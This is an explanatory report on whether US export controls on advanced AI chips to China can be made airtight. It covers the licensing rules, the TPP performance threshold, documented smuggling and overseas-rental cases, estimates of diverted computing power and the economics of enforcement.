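# Can semiconductor export controls be made airtight, or is a partly porous regime the likely policy outcome?

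## What do chip export controls restrict, and what would an airtight regime be?

An export control is a rule that forbids selling or transferring an item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules. Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the leading machine makers, have similar controls.

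The official purpose of the controls is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The same chips also help with weapons design and surveillance. But the agency called its approach "calibrated" and wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", so even its stated aim was not to cut China off from semiconductors altogether. Restricted chips still reach Chinese buyers, and people who agree on this disagree about whether the government can stop it and whether it should try to stop all of it.

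### The chip and the firms behind it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running one means multiplying and adding those numbers trillions of times. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. AI developers use large numbers of them to train a model on data and then to run it for users, which is called inference. In late 2024, one chip cost tens of thousands of dollars and a state-of-the-art data centre might hold 100,000 of them, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

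No single company makes such a chip from start to finish. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them. In China, Huawei designs the rival Ascend line. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor and consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom CSIS cites, estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

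The factories in turn depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, a Dutch company, builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older generation and exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines than one pass allows. SMIC has made AI chips for Huawei this way.

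Few firms control each step of chipmaking because entry is expensive and experience matters a great deal. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and pays for itself only at high volume and with few defects. Toolmakers refine their machines over decades with the same customers, who hesitate to risk a production line on a newcomer's equipment. As a result, a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, can withhold products that China cannot yet match. That leverage may not last. Ansari (2026) warned in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the opportunity to govern AI through its hardware, which depends on concentrated manufacturing, is shrinking.

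Chipmaking machines are few, heavy, and hard to move, install and maintain, whereas chips are made by the million and are easy for smugglers to hide. For that reason, CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* rates controls on machines as potentially effective and controls on chips as much less so.

### How a control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code; the code for AI chips is 3A090. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to a listed destination must apply for a licence, and officials judge the application under a published policy. For AI chips bound for China, that policy has usually been a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal. The law therefore contains no flat ban, and an administration can open or close the trade by changing the review policy without changing the definition of a restricted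 chip.

US export controls depend on the buyer as well as the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, a set of two dozen countries under a US arms embargo that also includes Iran, Russia and North Korea. Since October 2023 the controls on AI chips have also followed ownership, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam faces the same restrictions as its parent in Shenzhen. The US also keeps a blacklist of named firms and institutions, called the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed firm even with goods that other firms in the same country may buy freely. Because the list works by name, a listed firm can try to evade it by buying through a company that isn't on it. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had set up shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment.

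Korean and Taiwanese companies obey American chip controls because of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC's production lines relied on American machines, so in 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop it from making chips that Huawei had designed. The rule also covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. In December 2024 BIS extended it to chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with American equipment. CSIS pointed out that this could conceivably cover every chipmaking machine on Earth, including one that a Chinese firm builds entirely from Chinese chips. US officials don't expect Chinese firms inside China to comply. The rule works on companies in allied countries because they have a lot to lose if the United States catches them breaking it.

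These tools all act mainly at the moment of sale. The controls depend on someone being able to check how a buyer later uses a chip, detect its resale through a third country, and stop a restricted customer from renting the same computing power online or pooling many weaker chips. Ansari observed in April 2026 that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

### Measuring a chip

The threshold rests on a score called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

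TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical maximum. The formula multiplies by 2 because industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip can typically process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes the two rates comparable. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, has a TPP of 4,800, which is the main threshold.

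Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the common yardstick, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is about 3.3 times the chip threshold. (Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data in which many of the entries are zero, which the rule doesn't count.) TPP adds up across chips, so it can also measure whole data centres. The rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for renting to Chinese companies, equal to about 760 H100s. Instead of TPP, analysts often use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

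A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade, since a buyer could combine many small chips that each fall under 4,800. The rule therefore also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Memory has a separate limit on how much data it moves per second per square millimetre. Older memory can still go to China, but the seller must deal directly with the final user, who may not put it into AI chips.

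Once a threshold is published, designers can build chips that fall outside it. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Nvidia slowed that connection on the H100 and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. The H800 stayed on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. BIS dropped the connection-speed test in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, with far less arithmetic power than an H100 but faster access to memory, which TPP does not measure.

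### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS required licences to send advanced AI chips, and the machines for making advanced chips, to China.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip threshold around TPP and performance density, and extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese-owned firms abroad.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM and more kinds of machine, and widened its claim over foreign-made equipment.
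- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security also told chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one unless they have approved grounds to think otherwise.
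- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: The administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, an arrangement that the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) describes.
- January 2026: BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, up to a TPP of 21,000, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026).
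- May 2026: BIS confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the subsidiary sits.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, added licence requirements for five countries, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as generally expanding since 2022, "in fits and starts". The agency's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI)" where its earlier documents used "artificial intelligence".

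### Three meanings of "airtight"

Taken literally, an airtight regime would let no restricted chip reach China without a licence. A single smuggled server would breach that standard, and chips are so small and numerous that it is hard to see how any customs service could meet it for long.

A looser standard allows some chips through, as long as they are too few to matter. This is closer to how most people judge a police force or a tax authority, but it requires a way to decide how many chips are too many. Ten thousand smuggled H100s would add little to the computing power of a country that trains and runs AI for a billion people, but they could be plenty for one military laboratory.

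The most demanding standard concerns what China can get from anywhere, including its own factories. A government could catch every smuggler and still fail to meet this standard if Huawei and SMIC made enough good chips at home. *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It projects that robust enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the lead could be 17 times or only 5, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

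Rhodium's enforcement scenario also combines two changes that should be considered separately. In it, the United States both stops smuggling and unregulated rental and withdraws its licences for the H200. Smuggled chips are leakage, meaning computing power that reaches China without permission. Better policing would not reduce sales under H200 licences, because Washington chose to allow them. The 12-fold lead therefore does not measure what enforcement alone could achieve.

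Some cases are harder to classify. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, but the government's later decision to block it suggests that officials had never meant to allow the sale of such a powerful chip. The ownership rule is even less clear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have been free for 18 months to buy Nvidia's newest chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. If officials cannot agree on what the rule allowed, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a given sale was an enforcement failure.

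### Two views of what denial does

One view holds that a total cut-off defeats itself, because buyers who cannot get chips lawfully turn to smugglers, and a state that cannot rely on imports pays its own industry to replace them. CSIS makes much of this case, arguing that the controls led China to put more effort into developing its own chips and could eventually produce technology that overtakes the West's. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, similarly argued that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and throw away the chance to keep China dependent on American computing power. It is hard to tell how much the controls added to China's efforts, because we cannot observe what China would have done without them, and CSIS itself describes the Chinese programme as "existing" and "deeply subsidized" before they arrived.

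On the other view, controls should slow China's most dangerous capabilities and leave its ordinary economy room to develop. American policy has included something like this from the start, since one purpose of the original rules, as CSIS reads them, was to protect American firms' revenue by letting them keep selling less advanced technology to China. In practice, this approach works only if a government can tell military uses from civilian ones, or can find a level of performance that serves hospitals and factories well and weapons programmes badly. The government must also decide whether the permitted level stays fixed or rises as technology advances.

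Many people hold both views. Both conflict with the case for closing every gap, which Rhodium Group associates with the AI developer Anthropic and with many China hawks. They argue that AI is close to building its own successors and that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. If they are right, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will arrive too late to matter, and the first view is much weaker. If AI progresses more gradually, the long-run effect on Chinese industry could outweigh whatever the controls gain in the next two or three years.

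## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach Chinese users?

Whether a government can close the gaps in its controls depends on where the gaps are. Chinese companies get restricted computing power without a US licence mainly by buying smuggled servers or renting servers located abroad. At least one Chinese company also seems to have ordered chips from a foreign factory under another company's name. Researchers have studied smuggling in the most detail, but even the best estimates of its size vary by a factor of five.

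### Smuggled servers

Smugglers mostly deal in complete servers. An AI server typically holds eight GPUs and costs several hundred thousand dollars, so a few pallets can be worth millions. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers showed reporters 72 server units seized at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The paperwork described them as "computer components". Four months later, Malaysia intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, declared as electric components and bound for a second Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

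The largest case by value to reach an American court involves servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged an outside broker, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to send the servers to China without a licence. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme.

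Prosecutors allege that Liaw and the Taiwan manager worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Supermicro, supposedly for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To get the orders approved by Supermicro's compliance staff, the group allegedly forged records naming the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

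The trade looked like an ordinary export until the servers left the front company. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, BIS did not add licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand until November 2026. Before then, the main protection on this route was a check after export that the servers were still there. Supermicro carried out such a check in August 2025, and the Commerce Department also inspected the buyer. Prosecutors say the group had already sent the real servers to China and prepared for the inspections by setting out thousands of non-working replicas with swapped labels and serial numbers.

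The front company in this case bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly trace at least $510 million of servers to China, all from a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The total for the whole scheme is probably far higher, since prosecutors also allege that the company could not have stored or used what it ordered and that most of its servers went to China. The servers' power needs also support a higher total. The buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok, and Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

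Courts have resolved only part of this case. The broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

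Most other known cases are smaller, but many follow a similar pattern. Grunewald observes that in most of them, a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than it had any clear business use for, and got them anyway. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's early cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation, which he denies. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announces charges against three people over an alleged route through Thailand.

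Once restricted chips are inside China, dealers sell them largely in the open, because Chinese law does not forbid it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that those listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. WireScreen found that some Chinese dealers claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Reporters can therefore learn something about smuggling by talking to the sellers, which is much harder with most contraband.

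### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how hard it can be to establish whether smuggling happened. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to press reports that Grunewald cites.

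The 50,000 missing chips may since have been accounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Nobody has confirmed that number, and it is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed itself bought.

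Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026; NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). NPR described this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

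Huang's admission that smuggling happens was limited, and he gave no number. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. But he also testified that he had known of a government investigation into Megaspeed since 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after getting the impression that it didn't want inspectors to look inside some of the boxes. This is hard to reconcile with great confidence in the customer. Still, his testimony means that the company with the best commercial records no longer disputes that smuggling happens.

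Five days after the hearing, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) identifies as a Chinese electronics executive. Shao allegedly conspired with Liaw and others to divert servers to China, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. No court has tested these allegations either.

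### How much computing power has been smuggled?

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and the computing power behind it. The report covers chips that physically entered China up to the end of 2025. It estimates the total in two ways, first from how chips leave the lawful supply chain and then from how many sellers trade in them inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

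For the first method, Epoch built a database of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that it knew had failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which each count as more than two H100s. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. The other ten cases, which range from a college student with a handful of chips to Aperia with an alleged 10,000, account for only about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

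The database contains only discovered cases. To estimate the rest, Epoch needed a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered. It used a median of 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). There is little evidence for this rate. Epoch drew partly on estimated detection rates for other hidden crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

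Simple division shows how much depends on this one number. If 282,000 H100-equivalents are the detected part, the total is 282,000 divided by the detection rate:

| Detection rate | All allegations taken at face value (282,000) | Allegations discounted (about 153,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

At 25%, the face-value figure is more than twice Epoch's own median for this method, about 530,000. Epoch's figure is lower because it does not assume that every alleged chip reached China. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then assumes that reports in general are about 80% accurate.

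The right-hand column is a rough reconstruction of those discounts. The midpoints of the two ranges are about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. Adding 30,000 for the other cases makes 191,000, and 80% of that is about 153,000. Dividing that by each of the three detection rates gives results close to Epoch's median of 530,000 and its 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch drew random values from whole distributions rather than using midpoints, so the figures shouldn't match exactly.

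The method is also sensitive to single discoveries. An analyst who used it before the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were reported would have started from about 30,000 H100-equivalents and, assuming a 25% detection rate, estimated a total of only 120,000. One more case as large as those would raise the estimate sharply. If Nvidia has in fact found all of Megaspeed's chips, the database total falls to 171,000.

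Epoch's second method uses estimates of sales within China. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely annual sales of each, which it put at about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raised the upper limit for the months of 2025 when Washington also blocked Nvidia's weaker H20 and the black market surged. Some buyers arrange their own imports without a visible seller, so Epoch assumed that the market handles about 82% of smuggled chips and scaled the result up. This gave a median of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

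Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the second estimate (700,000) than to the first (530,000), because Epoch averaged random draws from two distributions with long upper tails. A very large draw raises the average much more than a very small one lowers it. Averaging also narrows the interval, so the combined figure looks more certain than either estimate.

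Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and 3% of the world's. It puts the computing power that China imported legally or made at home at roughly four times the alleged cases, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. On that basis, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. Even a fifth is not negligible, so through 2025 the controls were not airtight, even by the looser standard that allows some chips through as long as they are too few to matter.

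### Do other estimates and records agree?

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulated two kinds of operation: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of the purchase on to China. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, later extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI sets the three side by side, and its version of the CNAS median differs slightly from the rounded one:

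| Estimate | Year covered | Median chips | Median H100-equivalents | 90% interval, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The estimates are fairly close on the number of chips but further apart on computing power, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried newer models. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing power tripled.

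This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took the structure of its market model and several of its inputs from CNAS. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters misjudged how much a typical Chinese dealer sells, the error would affect every estimate in the table.

Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. This fits smuggling well, because an exporter who wants to avoid American controls has a reason to mislabel the goods in Malaysia, while the importer has much less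 reason to lie to Chinese customs.

At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the Chinese importers declared black-market prices, which can be twice as high, it would buy roughly 90,000. Either number would make this single route a substantial part of Epoch's total. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and the category also includes servers without restricted chips. So the gap is good evidence that large-scale smuggling through Malaysia is plausible, but it doesn't reliably measure the amount.

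C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were hidden in much larger contracts with obscure suppliers.

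These amounts are far smaller than the other estimates. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The records are more useful for identifying the buyers. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, the users the controls are chiefly meant to stop. A military laboratory needs relatively few chips, so a large fall in total smuggling might make little difference to it if it could still get some of the chips that were smuggled.

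### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. For example, a company in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and installs them in a local data centre. The Chinese customer rents them, supplies the training data, and takes the finished model back to China. Because the chips stay outside China, this was generally legal for years as long as neither their owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires licences for some large rentals.

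Megaspeed's rental business worked this way, with Alibaba among its customers. In its audit, Nvidia confirmed that 86,000 chips were in Southeast Asian data centres, more than the 50,000 it could not find. But Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Grunewald thinks these ties suggest that Megaspeed was close to being a Chinese firm, or that Alibaba was close to being the real owner of the servers. If either were true, the rental would have needed a licence even under the older rules.

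In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models there on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. Tom's Hardware reported that the engineers' firm had earlier signed its rental contract through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian data centre asked the firm to register a company in Malaysia instead.

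Renting computing power is less convenient than owning it. A data-centre operator can cut off a tenant, and the host government can order it to, whereas a smuggled server is permanently beyond Washington's reach. An army would also have good reason not to put secret data on a foreign company's machines. But for a commercial AI developer, a model trained in Malaysia is just as useful as one trained in Shenzhen.

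The rental business also makes smuggling harder to spot. A firm that rents computing power to real Chinese customers has a plausible reason to order tens of thousands of chips, so a large order alone is weak evidence of smuggling. If part of the order is then smuggled into China, the remaining servers help make the purchase look legitimate. CNAS included this kind of operation in its 2025 model, and US officials suspect that Megaspeed did something similar.

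Nobody has measured rental as carefully as smuggling, and Epoch's figure of 660,000 excludes it. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces may show what kind of chip a developer used, but they can't settle how much smuggling and rental each contribute, because a Blackwell smuggled into China would presumably leave the same trace as one rented abroad.

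### Chips that a foreign factory made for Huawei

Besides smuggling and rented computing power, chips can leak when a restricted company orders them from a manufacturer through an intermediary. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and American rules forbid TSMC to make advanced chips for it. In 2024, TSMC-made silicon turned up inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, then one of China's leading AI processors. Huawei had allegedly placed the orders through another Chinese company that was not on the list, according to *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

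The part was the die, the piece of silicon that holds a processor's circuits. A chip factory manufactures dies from a customer's design file and can't always tell from the file who will end up with the product. Like Supermicro's compliance staff, TSMC had a customer whose documents appeared to be in order. TSMC reported the possible violation to the US government in October 2024, and Washington asked it to stop shipping any advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Under the BIS rule of January 2025, which covers this kind of order, factories must presume that an advanced chip is restricted.

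The dies made up for Huawei's difficulty in getting working chips made in China. MERICS cites reports that as many as 80% of the comparable chips from SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, were faulty, because SMIC has to work without ASML's best machines. MERICS sees the affair as proof of a serious loophole, but also as a sign that the controls on chipmaking machines were hurting, since Huawei would probably not have taken the risk if SMIC could have met its needs.

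The TSMC dies also distort the statistics. Smuggling estimates leave them out because obtaining them didn't involve smuggling finished Nvidia chips. Counting every Ascend processor as Chinese-made overstates the output of China's factories by including dies made in Taiwan.

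## Could better enforcement close the gaps?

Better enforcement could probably stop much of the large-scale smuggling, because the biggest known schemes got past checks that the US government could make much stricter. It would do less to stop small purchases, and it can't recover chips that are already in China. How far the government should go also depends on cost, since each additional chip is likely to be harder to catch than the last.

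### Why chips are hard to police

A server may change hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers, some to companies such as Supermicro and Dell that build servers, and some through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that only a few major distributors supply a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it planned to divert the chips. A seller must ask questions when there are warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. The foreign reseller is liable too, but American officials would usually need help from its government to inspect its records or extradite its staff.

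The governments of transit countries may have little reason to help enforce the controls. Malaysia and Singapore earn money from the data centres and trading companies that handle the chips, and the restrictions serve American goals more than theirs. Malaysia has seized some servers, but Washington can't count on every transit country to do the same. Chinese police won't arrest dealers who resell the chips in China, because resale is legal there. Officials therefore have to catch the chips before they enter China.

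BIS has few people for this work. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials overseas and a budget of $122 million (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The unit polices much more than AI chips, and its recent cases involved chip-design software and car electronics. Kessler said it had more leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas for the unit. According to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), the whole agency received $235 million in 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would be too little.

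The people who review licence applications are busy too. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported that the licensing division had 218 employees for more than 30,000 applications a year, or nearly 140 each. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS spent most of its recent increases on controls against Russia and on a new office for technology supply chains.

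Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024 and well above the enforcement unit's budget. But the largest recent penalties fell on established companies, including $252 million for the toolmaker Applied Materials and $95 million for the software firm Cadence. A front company with a rented office can close instead of paying, so the amount BIS collects in fines is a poor measure of how much smuggling it prevents.

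### When does smuggling stop being profitable?

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $300,000 and can resell it in China for 1.5 times as much, or $450,000. Officials seize a share *p* of the servers, and the smuggler loses the full purchase price each time. The average profit per server is:

(1 − *p*) × $450,000 − $300,000

The smuggler's expected profit reaches zero when *p* is one third. If the server resells for twice its purchase price, officials would have to seize half of all shipments to remove the profit. More generally, the break-even seizure rate is 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the resale price divided by the purchase price. Freight, bribes and brokers' fees lower this rate. If they add $50,000 per server, smuggling for resale at 1.5 times the purchase price breaks even at a seizure rate of about 22%.

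Penalties lower the rate much further. If each seizure also costs the smuggler a penalty *F*, the break-even rate becomes the profit on a successful delivery divided by the resale price plus *F*. The penalty can be a fine, or the amount that the smuggler would pay to stay out of prison:

| Penalty per seized server | Break-even rate at 1.5 times the price | Break-even rate at twice the price |
|---|---|---|
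| None | 33% | 50% |
| $300,000 | 20% | 33% |
| $1 million | 10% | 19% |
| $3 million | 4% | 8% |

A heavy penalty can therefore deter smugglers even when few shipments are seized, but only those a court can reach. In the Supermicro case, the manager from the Taiwan office has still not appeared in court. A dealer who never leaves China risks little more than losing the server.

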